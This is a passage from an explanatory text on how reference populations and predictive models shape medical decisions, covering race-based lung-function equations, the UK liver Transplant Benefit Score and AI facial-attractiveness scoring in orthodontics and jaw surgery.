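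Defenders of slavery used lung measurements as evidence that Black people were physically deficient. Modern spirometers came to adjust for race automatically. Brown University's *Spirometry* (2013) describes a review by Lundy Braun, who found that the research behind this adjustment rarely defined race.

In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative published separate reference equations for predicting healthy lung volumes in white, Black, North East Asian and South East Asian people. The equations for Black people predicted smaller volumes, so a Black patient had to have a lower reading than a white patient to count as impaired.

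The case for separate norms is that healthy people in these groups have different average readings. *Strategies for the Management of a Pulmonary Function Laboratory* says that reference equations should ideally represent the community a laboratory serves. But suppose a mining town based its norm on miners who had never been diagnosed with lung disease. Years of dust would have slightly damaged many of their lungs, and their readings would still count as normal. If Black Americans in the reference samples had more undiagnosed lung damage, for example because of where they lived and worked, separate norms would hide it in the same way.

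In 2021, the American Thoracic Society and the European Respiratory Society said that fixed adjustment factors for race were inappropriate. The Global Lung Function Initiative responded in 2022 with GLI Global, a single equation derived from the same data that amounts to a weighted average of the racial groups. The American society recommended race-neutral interpretation in 2023. By early 2024, GLI Global was the only set of spirometry equations that either society endorsed.

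Professional societies made the decision, under pressure from other groups. The NYC Health Department credits a coalition of New York health systems with successfully lobbying the American Thoracic Society. Other organizations set the rules that depend on the equations. The National Fire Protection Association sets lung standards for firefighters, the American Medical Association publishes ratings of impairment, and the Department of Veterans Affairs decides what disabled veterans receive. All three state their thresholds as percentages of the predicted value. If a fire department adopts GLI Global and keeps its old cut-off, it changes who can become a firefighter without anyone reconsidering how much lung capacity the job requires.

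### Who changes category

In 2024, American researchers published estimates of the effects of switching the whole country from the 2012 equations to GLI Global. They used data on 369,077 people from five studies and registries in the United States and Britain, and projected the results onto 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79. About 12.5 million people could gain or lose a finding of impaired breathing. The table shows the net change for Black and white Americans.

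| Outcome | Black Americans | White Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volumes without signs of obstruction | 2.34 million more | 5.37 million fewer |
| Moderate or severe chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 428,000 more | 1.10 million fewer |
| Lung function too low for firefighting | 754,000 more | 1.27 million fewer |
| Veterans' disability payments per year | $1.10 billion more | $0.52 billion less |

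The firefighting figures cover adults exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom don't plan to become firefighters. The payment changes would affect people more directly. About 216,000 Black veterans would receive more, usually $1,991 or $4,110 a year, and 150,000 white veterans would lose one of those amounts.

The change therefore both helps and harms Black patients. A Black veteran may receive more money for the same lung function that now disqualifies a Black applicant from a fire department. The researchers also cite a study in which surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients. This could spare patients dangerous complications if their lungs were weaker than the old equations suggested, but otherwise it could deny them an operation that might cure them.

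Reference values also affect who can join a drug trial. *Comparison of different reference values for lung function* describes a Dutch study of the entry rules for a trial in pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Patients had to score at least 30% of the predicted value on a test of how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. A switch to newer reference values, unrelated to race, would have made several more patients eligible.

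The American team found that the two sets of equations predicted symptoms, hospital visits, new disease and death about equally well, so these outcomes did not show which norm was right. The differences, on a measure equivalent to AUC, ranged from −0.008 to 0.011. At the usual cut-off for abnormal lungs, GLI Global identified more of the Black participants who had or developed these problems, but also flagged more who didn't. Among Hispanic and white participants, it did the opposite. The equations therefore differed mainly in how they distributed misses and false alarms between groups.

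*Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* offers more support for the new norm. Among Black patients whom GLI Global reclassified from normal to abnormal, FEV1 changed over time much as it did in Black patients who were abnormal by both equations. White patients reclassified from abnormal to normal resembled those who were normal by both. These results suggest that the new categories aren't arbitrary, but they come from a single centre and can't show what level of lung function should entitle someone to a pension.

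Some supporters of the change also want compensation for past errors. In a 2025 article summarised by Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, Khazanchi and colleagues call for remedies for patients whose disability payments may have been too low because of race-based equations. This would resemble the correction of kidney waiting times, but calculating each person's loss would require deciding that the new norm had been right all along.

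### Other countries and adoption by 2026

American equations can fit poorly elsewhere, with or without a race term. *Evaluation of Race-Neutral Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in an Indian Population* tested several of them on 412 people in Chandigarh, because earlier data had shown that the 2009 equation substantially overestimated GFR in Indians. The 2021 equation generally gives higher estimates than the 2009 one for people whom laboratories don't record as Black. Switching to the 2021 equation, which was meant to make American care fairer, would therefore probably worsen this error in India.

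European researchers developed their own creatinine equation, but *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer* notes that they included no Black patients. Leaving race out of an equation doesn't make its reference population diverse. In Britain, researchers compared two newer equations, including the European one, with the 1999 American equation. GMJ News' *New kidney function equations show promise across ethnic groups* (2026) reports that both were more accurate across ethnic groups, particularly for South Asians, but that doctors still need studies of patient outcomes before adopting them widely.

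Researchers in Tanzania derived local reference equations for lung function. *Spirometric reference equations and lung function testing in adults from Southwestern Tanzania* reports that 33 of 343 participants had impaired lungs by this standard, and compares the results with those from the global equations. A local norm avoids judging Tanzanians by the lungs of people elsewhere, but like the norm in the mining town, it could hide damage that is common locally.

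In the United States, the new kidney equation spread quickly at first. AMA's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs told all its laboratories to switch by April 2022 and that most said they had. But *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) reports that adoption was still uneven in October 2026. One obstacle has been decisions about medication. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations were still urging the country to use race-free estimates when making them.

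Lung testing is also changing. Mass General Brigham and the University of California, San Francisco, have adopted GLI Global, and the American Thoracic Society is trying to speed up its use elsewhere. *Un consenso internacional fija los 10 factores que deben registrarse* (Europa Press, September 2026) reports that 27 experts from an international task force agreed on ten factors clinics should record when they test a patient's lungs. If clinics record these consistently, researchers may be able to work out how much of the difference in lung function between groups comes from harm that a norm shouldn't treat as healthy.

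## Who should be offered a scarce liver first?

A new kidney equation can change when someone joins a transplant list, but there are never enough organs for everyone on it, so someone has to choose which patients are offered one. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, reported that 781 people were waiting for a liver on 31 March 2025. Until 2018, it offered most livers to a transplant centre in the donor's region, where doctors usually chose the patient in greatest need. On 20 March 2018, it introduced the National Liver Offering Scheme, which ranks most adult patients across the country by a Transplant Benefit Score.

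The score is a statistical model in the same family as QRISK3, and many people wouldn't call it AI. But its designers had to choose what to predict and over what period, as the designers of a neural network would. A neural network trained to predict the same thing from the same records would probably have ranked patients in much the same order.

### Need, utility or benefit

The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the health service considered. Livers could go first to the sickest people (need), to the people who would live longest after a transplant (utility), or to the people who would gain the most extra life from one (benefit). The table shows three invented patients.

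| | Years of life without a transplant | Years of life with one | Years gained | Years gained within five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.3 | 6 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Patient B | 1 | 12 | 11 | 4 |
| Patient C | 4 | 14 | 10 | 1 |

Patient A would come first if livers were allocated by need, B if by benefit and C if by utility. Most countries allocate livers by need, which is easy to explain, and doctors can predict fairly well who will die without a transplant. But the sickest patients may not live as long afterwards. Allocating by utility gets the most years of life from each liver, but the sickest patients have to wait, and survival after a transplant is hard to predict. Benefit is a compromise between need and utility, and the charity says it is the hardest of the three to check.

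In November 2014, a working group recommended allocating livers by benefit. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* explains that the UK judges an allocation scheme by how long people survive after joining the list, rather than after their operation. This matters because a scheme could improve survival after transplants by giving livers to healthier people while sicker people died waiting.

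### How the score works

When a suitable liver becomes available, software predicts how long each matching patient would live with that liver and how long they would live without a transplant. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* says that the resulting score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. The version in NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) uses 16 and six. These include the patient's age, type of liver disease and several blood results, and the donor's age and cause of death.

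Each prediction comes from a model with the same kind of formula as QRISK3, which gives the patient's chance of still being alive on each day. Adding up these chances over the 1,826 days in five years gives the number of days the patient can expect to live within that period. The score is then

score = expected days with this liver − expected days without a transplant

and the patient with the highest score gets the offer. (Strictly, the days with a transplant end if the new liver fails, and the days without one end if the patient becomes too ill to stay on the list.)

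Not every liver goes through this ranking. People with sudden liver failure come first. For most of the remaining livers from donors who died of brain injury, the software randomly picks one of two lists. It has a 90% chance of picking the list ranked by score, which covers chronic liver disease and the most common liver cancer, and a 10% chance of picking a list of people with other conditions, ranked by waiting time. Livers from donors who died because their heart stopped are about twice as likely to fail, and they go to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors choose the patient.

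### What the five-year limit does

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of patients survive for five years after a transplant. With a limit of five years, nearly everyone's expected survival with a new liver is about four and a half years, so differences in the score come almost entirely from how long people would live without one. The last column of the table shows that stopping the count at five years makes benefit favour patient A, as need does, instead of patient B.

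The limit also affects patients of different ages. A study published in 2024 covered people assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. The researchers calculated Transplant Benefit Scores from each patient's age and blood results, using representative synthetic data for other inputs. Of 2,093 patients with chronic liver disease, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the waiting list.

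| Median | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 1,317 | 706 |

UKELD is a British measure of how severe a patient's liver disease is, based on blood tests. The two groups were equally ill by this measure and by American and European ones. Nearly all of the gap in their scores came from predicted survival without a transplant, which differed by 598 days. Predicted survival after a transplant differed by only 26 days. Some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60.

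Most people would expect a score for years gained to favour the young. Suppose a 65-year-old would live 0.7 years without a transplant and 12 years with one, and a 30-year-old would live 2.4 years without one and 35 with one. The table shows how many years each would gain if the scheme counted only a limited period.

| Period counted | 65-year-old | 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.3 | 2.6 |
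| 10 years | 9.3 | 7.6 |
| 20 years | 11.3 | 17.6 |
| No limit | 11.3 | 32.6 |

The order reverses when the limit reaches 13.7 years, so doubling it from five years to ten would not change who gets this liver.

The developers chose five years because they had no data for a longer period. According to Narayanan and colleagues, a patient group warned through official channels in 2015 that the five-year limit would underestimate what younger people gain. The scheme began three years later with the limit in place.

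### The case for the scheme

In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues compared deaths before and after the scheme began. Over its first two years, fewer people died waiting and people survived longer after joining the list, while survival after transplants did not get worse. Death rates on the list also became about equal across age groups. Older patients had been more likely to die waiting under the old system, so the scheme's developers can argue that older people's higher scores correct an earlier unfairness.

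The later figures are less impressive. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, from October 2025, gives the share of adults who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. That share was 10% to 11% in the years before the scheme and between 6% and 12% in the periods since it began. These figures don't show a lasting improvement. They also don't show that the scheme stopped working, because they are raw percentages and the period includes the pandemic.

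It is also hard to tell how much of the early improvement came from the score. When the score was introduced, livers also began to go to patients anywhere in the country, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that this may have helped very ill patients in regions that had been short of organs. Before the scheme began, Allen and colleagues simulated allocation by need alone, by utility alone and by benefit, and benefit came out best. That supports choosing benefit, but a simulation can't show what caused the fall in deaths after 2018.

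Younger patients could get a liver through the scheme, but they waited longer than older ones. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, went too far in telling the *Financial Times* in 2023 that patients under 45 could never score highly enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied to similar claims that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received a liver through the score over three financial years, and another 285 by other routes. TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm* cites health service figures, first reported by the BBC, showing that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than patients over 60.

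A better argument for the short limit is that younger patients can often wait. The score compares having this liver with never having a transplant, but someone who misses one offer may get another. In the example above, suppose the 65-year-old will die before a second liver arrives, and let c be the chance that the 30-year-old gets one in time. Assume that the 30-year-old would gain as many years from a later transplant as from this one. The expected gains in years are then

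65-year-old first: 11.3 + 32.6c

30-year-old first: 32.6

The first is larger if c is above about 65%. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's annual figures, about 70% of people who join the main list get a liver within two years, so putting the older patient first might well save more life in total. However, c depends on the rule itself. If older patients with higher scores keep joining the list, the 30-year-old keeps missing out and becomes less likely to get a transplant in time. The argument works only if the scheme also predicts that chance, which the score doesn't include.

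### Why patients with cancer rarely got livers

People with liver cancer made up a fifth of the adults who joined the non-emergency list in the year before the scheme began. During the scheme's first three years, excluding a break early in the pandemic, they rarely received a liver through the score. According to Narayanan and colleagues, researchers found that this was because the model predicted that, of two otherwise identical patients, the one with cancer would survive longer without a transplant. Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) raised the problem in a letter to *The Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, and called for more transparency.

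The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a methods paper from November 2021, shows that patients with cancer typically joined the list with much better liver function. Their median level of bilirubin, a waste product that a failing liver can't clear, was 21 micromoles per litre, compared with 57 for the others. So patients with cancer could plausibly survive longer on the list as a group, but that doesn't mean getting cancer would lengthen a particular patient's life.

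The methods paper suggests another possible cause. The models allowed death rates to vary with the year a patient joined the list, so the software had to assign new patients to one of the old years. It treated new patients without cancer as if they had joined in 2006, which had the highest estimated death rate of the seven years in the data, nearly five times the rate for 2009. It treated those with cancer as if they had joined in 2009, when their estimated death rate was well below that of 2010 or 2011. This choice made patients without cancer look more urgent than almost any other choice would have, and may have pushed patients with cancer further down the ranking. The statisticians ran 14 simulations, many of them to test different years and newer data.

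A more basic difficulty is that very ill patients often get transplants quickly, so their records don't show how long they would have lived without one. Suppose five patients are very ill and five are mildly ill. Four of the very ill patients get a transplant at once and the fifth dies, while all the mildly ill patients survive. Among the six who didn't get a transplant, one died, a death rate of 17%. To estimate the death rate with no transplants, a statistician can count the very ill patient who stayed on the list five times, once for each very ill patient. That gives five deaths out of ten, or 50%. The developers used a version of this method, but it makes the estimates depend heavily on a few people, and it goes wrong if the patients who got livers were ill in ways the records don't show.

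NHS Blood and Transplant updated the score in October 2022, after it became clear that patients with cancer were getting few offers. The statisticians proposed assigning new patients to the most recent group of years and dropping inputs that didn't clearly help prediction. They also found that few people were still waiting after two years, so the records contained little evidence about years three to five. They agreed to fill the gap with an estimated survival curve that drew on other registries. The score therefore relied partly on informed guesswork for years three to five, but ignored later years for lack of data.

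Oddly, in the updated model proposed for patients without cancer, people in hospital had only 55% of the death rate of otherwise similar people at home. This resembles the pneumonia model that rated asthmatics as low-risk because doctors had treated them so aggressively. One possible explanation is that the sickest people in hospital got livers quickly and dropped out of the waiting-list records. The lower predicted death rate would have moved patients in hospital down the ranking. In May 2023, after its monitoring committee discussed the matter, NHS Blood and Transplant set the effect of being in hospital to zero.

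### The 2025 review

Patients had little chance of finding such problems themselves. The *Financial Times* reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis, learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and health service staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She eventually found an online calculator, built by a team under the surgeon Ewen Harrison, which showed her how strongly age affected the result. She couldn't appeal the score, and her doctors couldn't override it.

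NHS Blood and Transplant opened a formal review of the scheme and invited patients to comment. In a joint statement of 14 April 2025 (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025), seven patient organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider the weight given to age and the five-year limit, since longer records were now available. They also asked for an independent expert review of the calculation and a clear public explanation of it. They acknowledged that fewer people had died waiting, but argued that survival was too narrow a measure. One patient, who had a transplant at 39 after more than three years on the list, had been too ill to work or do anything but sleep on the sofa. Another, who had a transplant at 27, had made plans for suicide while waiting.

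The reviewers presented draft recommendations in September 2025. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a response from a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a disease of the bile ducts that doctors often diagnose in people's twenties or thirties, lists several of them:

- the new scheme should not use age as an unadjusted variable
- a needs-based score should include quality of life and clinical factors beyond UKELD
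- patients should have a way to appeal against their priority
- a calculator should let people work out their scores

Moving from benefit to need is a smaller change than it sounds, because the five-year limit had already made the score mostly a measure of need. The treatment of age may be the bigger change. UKELD doesn't include age, so a score built on it would initially rank the typical older and younger patients in the Edinburgh study as equally urgent. If older patients die sooner at the same UKELD, more of them would then die waiting. Narayanan and colleagues would rather keep age in the model and adjust the results until the ages of recipients match what society considers fair, although they admit that leaving age out would be easier to defend to the public.

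PSC Support welcomed the recommendations but wanted doctors to keep control of the livers that go to local centres until the new scheme had proved fair. Some of its members had received livers this way when the national score left them waiting, although these livers are more likely to fail. The charity also worried about delay, because some changes agreed earlier had not been made for more than five years.

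In November 2025, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research*, statisticians were still examining what effects the recommendations would have. The review was complete by the end of the year, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. Rowe, who is now helping to replace or repair the Transplant Benefit Score, had co-written the 2023 letter about its implausible results. *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, published in July 2026, still described the scheme as using the score.

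### What better predictions would settle

Some of the scheme's problems were plain errors. For example, the model implied that liver cancer or a stay in hospital keeps people alive, and the developers changed it once they learned this. Better records of what happens to people on the list would also help show whether older patients have so much less time than younger ones with similar blood results.

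The five-year limit is harder to classify. If the aim was to maximise years of life, five-year survival was a proxy, like medical spending in the American care programme, and longer records are a reason to replace it. But someone would still have to choose a new limit and decide whether a year of life two decades from now should count as much as next year. In the earlier example, the 65-year-old comes first with a ten-year limit and the 30-year-old comes first with a twenty-year limit, even though each patient's predicted survival is the same in both cases.

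Perfect predictions wouldn't end the disagreement over need and benefit either. Someone who puts need first could know that the 30-year-old would gain 32.6 years and the 65-year-old 11.3, and still choose the 65-year-old, who would die in about eight months without the liver.

Fairness between people of different ages is a separate question from how many years a transplant adds. Suppose the 65-year-old and the 30-year-old would each gain ten years. Their claims are equal by that measure, but one would live to about 75 and the other to about 40. The patient group that objected in 2015 argued that younger people had not yet had the chance to live their lives, and on this view the 30-year-old should come first. Others would reply that ten years matter as much to a 65-year-old as to anyone else, and that a health service shouldn't rank its patients by age.

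Trivedi said patients also raised the question of responsibility. Younger people were often born with liver disease or developed it as children, while older people's disease was more often linked to drinking. Narayanan and colleagues doubt that any committee would want to decide how much priority a drinker should lose. They argue that automated systems tend to favour whatever designers can easily count, such as days of life, and that a society should adopt that way of thinking only through a democratic process.

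Counting quality of life can raise or lower a patient's priority, depending on how the scheme does it. If suffering on the waiting list is treated as a form of need, a patient who can't sleep because of itching moves up. But someone with a lasting disability moves down if the scheme gives less value to each year after a transplant when the patient is in poorer health. PSC Support is asking for suffering to count as need, and accepts that doctors don't yet have a validated way to measure quality of life for this purpose.

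A health service can also give an age group priority without predicting benefit. The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026) reports that British children had been waiting five times as long as adults for a heart, partly because the rules placed them behind adults when the donor was 16 or older. Doctors and families objected, and on 2 December 2026 NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week.

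## Who decides what a good face looks like?

Transplant statisticians can count the days a patient survives. In some other treatments, part of the result is how the patient looks, which has no comparable unit. *Assessment of Perceived Facial Age Changes Following Orthognathic Surgery Using Artificial Intelligence* lists several reasons people have surgery to move their jaws, including unhappiness with their appearance, psychosocial problems and difficulty speaking or breathing. Appearance is also part of the aim in orthodontics, cleft lip repair, plastic surgery and skin treatment.

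Surgeons have usually judged appearance by eye, sometimes with a panel of raters. Patcas, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial intelligence in medico-dental diagnostics of the face*, object that professionals learn rules of beauty that patients often don't share, and that an individual patient can't consult a panel. They suggest that software could score each patient's face, and that AI could make funding decisions by insurers and health services more impartial. An insurer that relied on such a score would still be using somebody's standard of beauty to decide whose operation to pay for.

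### How developers build an attractiveness model

Perdikaris, Makrygiannakis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for facial attractiveness assessment in orthodontics*, describe a typical model. They started with photographs of 750 white men and 750 white women from SCUT-FBP5500, a public collection of 5,500 faces. Sixty volunteers had scored the faces from 1 to 5, and each face's average score served as its label.

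The researchers trained a neural network on 70% of the photographs without programming it to measure features such as noses or chins. Training reduced the squared difference between the network's score and the label, and stopped when the scores no longer improved on another 10% of the photographs. On the remaining 20%, the network's scores differed from the labels by an average of 0.215 points.

Clinicians can run a finished model on photographs from before and after treatment and treat the change in score as the treatment's effect. Perdikaris and colleagues want tests on orthodontic patients before anyone uses their model in a clinic. A team including Raphael Patcas, a Zurich orthodontist, had already made this kind of before-and-after comparison with another model. *Applying artificial intelligence to assess the impact of orthognathic treatment* (2019) covers 2,164 photographs of 146 patients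 who had jaw surgery. The score rose for 74.7% of the patients, and the average change was 1.22 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The network's error of 0.215 points shows only how well it reproduces the volunteers' average score. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018), who assembled the collection, call this average the "ground-truth" in *SCUT-FBP5500*. They describe the volunteers, who were aged 18 to 27, as Asian. The volunteers' scores for a face usually had a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7, so the network came closer to the average than a typical volunteer did.

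In effect, 60 young Asian adults set the standard for a tool meant for white patients. Perdikaris and colleagues acknowledge that raters' backgrounds may affect their scores, and say nobody should treat these labels as a universal standard for white faces.

### Ratings from a dating app

The network in the jaw surgery study had learned from more than 17 million ratings, far more than a small panel could provide. In a later study, *Using artificial intelligence to determine the influence of dental aesthetics*, some of the same researchers (Obwegeser, Timofte and colleagues, 2022) report that their 17 million ratings came from Blinq, a dating app.

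*Some like it hot* (Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool, 2015) explains where these ratings came from. The app showed users photographs of people of the sex they were interested in, and users liked or disliked each one. The researchers removed users who were underage, over 37, gay or bisexual, which left 8,560 men and 4,650 women with a median age of 25. Men gave 11.27 million ratings, of which 44.81% were likes. Women gave 6.05 million, of which 8.58% were likes, so a score based on raw likes would put the average man far below the average woman.

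Obwegeser and colleagues trained their network only on photographs of women, so its score reflects which women the app's heterosexual male users liked. They photographed 40 young women with straight teeth, then photographed them again with a removable attachment that made their teeth look crooked. The women also posed with earrings, horn-rimmed glasses or red lipstick.

| | Crooked teeth | Straight teeth |
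|---|---|---|
| No accessories | 46.5 | 49.7 |
| Earrings | 45.0 | 48.0 |
| Glasses | 38.2 | 41.7 |
| Lipstick | 50.2 | 51.5 |

Lipstick raised the score by 1.8 to 3.7 points, more than the 1.22 points patients gained from jaw surgery in the earlier study. The two studies used different networks, so the points may not be comparable. Even if they are, the larger gain doesn't make lipstick a better treatment for a misaligned jaw. Likes on a dating app, though good evidence of whom its users want to meet, are a poor proxy for whether an operation succeeded. Obwegeser and colleagues say their method "will not generate any new truth" and don't propose it for diagnosis or treatment planning.

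The score can also change for reasons unrelated to treatment. Rothe and colleagues found that popular Instagram filters raised their model's predictions. Patcas and colleagues warn that happy expressions make faces more attractive, so a patient who looks relieved after treatment might score higher because of their expression rather than the surgery. They recommend retraining such networks on medical photographs taken under controlled conditions.

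*Facial attractiveness of cleft patients* (Patcas, Timofte and colleagues, 2019) compared scores from a network trained on more than 17 million ratings with scores from 15 laypeople, 14 orthodontists and 10 oral surgeons. The network and the judges rated photographs of 20 people with a treated cleft and 10 people without one. The network gave the cleft patients an average of 4.75, close to the orthodontists' 4.82 and the surgeons' 4.74, while laypeople gave them 4.24. However, the network scored the people without a cleft lower than the cleft patients, and significantly lower than any group of judges did.

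One possible explanation is that the app had few photographs of people with clefts, so the network never learned how raters respond to them. Some people might welcome a score that a scar doesn't affect, but such a score can't show whether an operation to reduce the scar has worked.

The judges also disagreed with one another. Oral surgeons' scores for the same cleft patient typically varied by about 2 points around the average. A network avoids this variation by giving much the same score every time, but some of the surgeons' disagreement may come from different standards. *Nasolabial Appearance in 5-Year-Old Patients with Repaired Complete Unilateral Cleft Lip* suggests that professionals may allow for how severe the cleft was and how difficult it was to repair, while laypeople may judge only what they see. A single score can't be a judgement of both the surgeon's skill and the patient's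 looks. Studies conflict on whether professionals or laypeople are harsher.

### What an average hides

The choice of raters can decide which face wins. Suppose that 100 people score two possible profiles for the same patient.

| | Profile A | Profile B |
|---|---|---|
| Score from each of 80 raters | 7 | 5 |
| Score from each of the other 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Average of all 100 raters | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Average with the two groups weighted equally | 5.5 | 6.5 |

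Profile A has the higher average if every rater counts equally, but profile B does if the two groups count equally. If the larger group has weight w and the smaller group has weight 1 − w, profile A averages 4 + 3w and profile B averages 8 − 3w, so profile A comes out ahead only if w is above two-thirds. Whoever recruits the raters sets w, often without thinking about it.

Equal weighting isn't obviously fairer. It favours profile B because the smaller group scores the profiles 4 points apart, while the larger group scores them only 2 points apart. The smaller group's 20 raters may feel more strongly, or they may use more of the scale. If each rater had named a favourite instead, equal weighting would have produced a tie.

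A network trained on the overall averages would learn to give the profiles 6.4 and 5.6, although nobody in either group gave those scores. Rothe and colleagues thought average beauty was less meaningful than average age, and wrote a program to predict which photographs a particular man would like. Using only the woman's photograph, it predicted 76% of men's ratings correctly. The clinical studies went back to giving each face a single score.

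Researchers often report high agreement between raters, which seems to support the use of averages. In *Role of initial facial attractiveness in the perceived aesthetic outcome*, for example, agreement was 0.88 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But these figures describe the reliability of the panel's average. If r is the reliability of one person's ratings, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of k people as

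R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and 20 raters, R is 6/6.7, or 0.90. So a panel can produce a very stable average even if its members often disagree. Adding people with similar tastes makes the average even more stable, but it doesn't show what anyone else would think.

### Golden ratios and average skulls

Some older standards of beauty don't need raters. The best known is the golden ratio. A line is divided in this ratio when the whole line is to the longer part as the longer part is to the shorter. If the shorter part is 1 and the longer part is φ, then

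(φ + 1)/φ = φ

which gives φ = (1 + √5)/2, or about 1.618. By this standard, a face 13 cm wide should be about 21 cm long.

The traditional case for the golden ratio does not show that people prefer faces with those proportions. *Multiracial Facial Golden Ratio and Evaluation of Facial Appearance* gives that case: the ancient Greeks associated beauty with order and proportion, people have treated the ratio as ideal for centuries, and it appears in plants, seashells and skeletons.

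Studies of faces mostly count against the claim that the golden ratio is linked to beauty. *Art or Science?* describes a study of 286 Malaysians in which only 17.1% of facial proportions matched the ratio. Ideal faces may be rare, so a better test is whether attractive faces match it. *Proportions of the aesthetic African-Caribbean face* found that they did not, and cites similar results for Brazilian women and for European men and women. Naini (2024), in *The golden ratio*, examined the claims in clinical journals and found no convincing evidence that the ratio is linked to facial beauty, and no evidence to support using it to plan surgery. Kumar and Varshney (2026), in *Training AI Models for Aesthetic Facial Evaluation*, report that some developers still use it to train attractiveness models.

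Jaw surgeons also rely on cephalometry, which compares measurements of a patient's skull with population averages. Unlike the golden ratio, these averages come from real people. But *Text-Guided Inpainting for Aesthetic Prediction in Orthofacial Surgery* (Abbate, Carraturo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the averages vary between populations. For example, Japanese people's chins tend to be further back than white people's, and North Indians tend to have more convex faces and more prominent lips. A surgeon who used averages from white patients might treat a typical North Indian profile as a deformity.

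As with kidneys and lungs, someone has to choose the reference population. Even with the right one, a surgeon knows only which facial features are common in it, and a patient may not want a common face.

### Do people everywhere like the same faces?

A defender of a single standard could argue that people around the world have similar tastes. Kumar and Varshney describe a study of 1,550 faces from 10 populations that partly supports this. In every population, raters found faces with unusual proportions less attractive and women's faces with feminine features more attractive. But symmetry, which many people assume is essential to beauty, had no significant effect, and masculine features had no consistent effect in men's faces.

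People who all prefer typical proportions may not share a single ideal face, because what looks typical depends on which faces they usually see. If Japanese and white raters both like an average chin, they may still disagree about where the chin should be.

Some preferences differ between groups of raters. In one comparison that Kumar and Varshney cite, Japanese and American raters gave broadly similar scores, but Japanese raters put more emphasis on raised eyebrows in men and small mouths in women. In another, Chinese raters associated attractiveness in Chinese faces with lighter skin, while European raters associated it with warmer, yellower skin.

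Collecting photographs from more ethnic groups doesn't solve this problem, because the raters still apply their own standards. Kumar and Varshney cite a model that was trained on a multi-ethnic collection but still gave different scores to different ethnic groups. Fewer than 10% of the comparisons between groups met the researchers' criteria for similar scores.

When a model predicts disease, average scores may differ between ethnic groups because the disease is more common in some than in others. No test can show that one ethnic group is more beautiful than another, so the case for requiring equal average scores is stronger for rating facial beauty than for diagnosis. Kumar and Varshney warn that this requirement could still conflict with respect for each culture's own preferences.

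A universal preference wouldn't settle what surgeons should aim for either. Even if everyone preferred younger faces, a 60-year-old could reasonably want to look 60.

### AI that draws faces and gives advice

AI can now draw the face a surgeon might aim for. Abbate and colleagues used DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, to alter the profiles of 89 patients waiting for jaw surgery in Naples. They asked it for the profiles of popular actors, influencers with many followers, the "sexiest" women and men, and runway models. It produced four pictures for each request, and one surgeon picked the most natural and surgically feasible.

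The researchers then asked whether the altered profiles were more pleasing than the originals. A panel of eight surgeons said yes 94% of the time, and six members of the public said yes 85% of the time. Among the patients, who each judged their own profile, 79% said yes.

These figures overstate how much patients and surgeons agreed. If patients say yes 79% of the time and surgeons 94%, their answers will match about 76% of the time by chance. After allowing for chance, the researchers found poor agreement in 75% of cases and only fair agreement in the rest. They describe the profiles as patient-specific, but they used the same four requests for everyone, and the patients didn't choose them.

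An image generator may also favor certain appearances without being asked to. *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* warns that generators can show too many white patients and patients of normal weight.

*The Potential of AI-Powered Face Enhancement Technologies in Face-Driven Orthodontic Treatment Planning* proposes that changes made by an ordinary photo app could guide orthodontists. The researchers used FaceApp to enhance 50 computer-generated faces and asked 441 people to rate the faces before and after. If orthodontists followed the app's changes, its developers would be helping to decide what patients' faces should look like.

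Other tools show patients what a procedure might do. Landau, Kassir and Goldust (2025), in *Transforming Aesthetic Medicine With Generative Artificial Intelligence*, say that 3D simulators such as Crisalix help patients form realistic expectations. Kumar and Varshney warn that a biased simulator could change a patient's apparent ethnicity in the picture. Someone who asked for a slightly smaller nose might then unknowingly agree to a much more extensive change.

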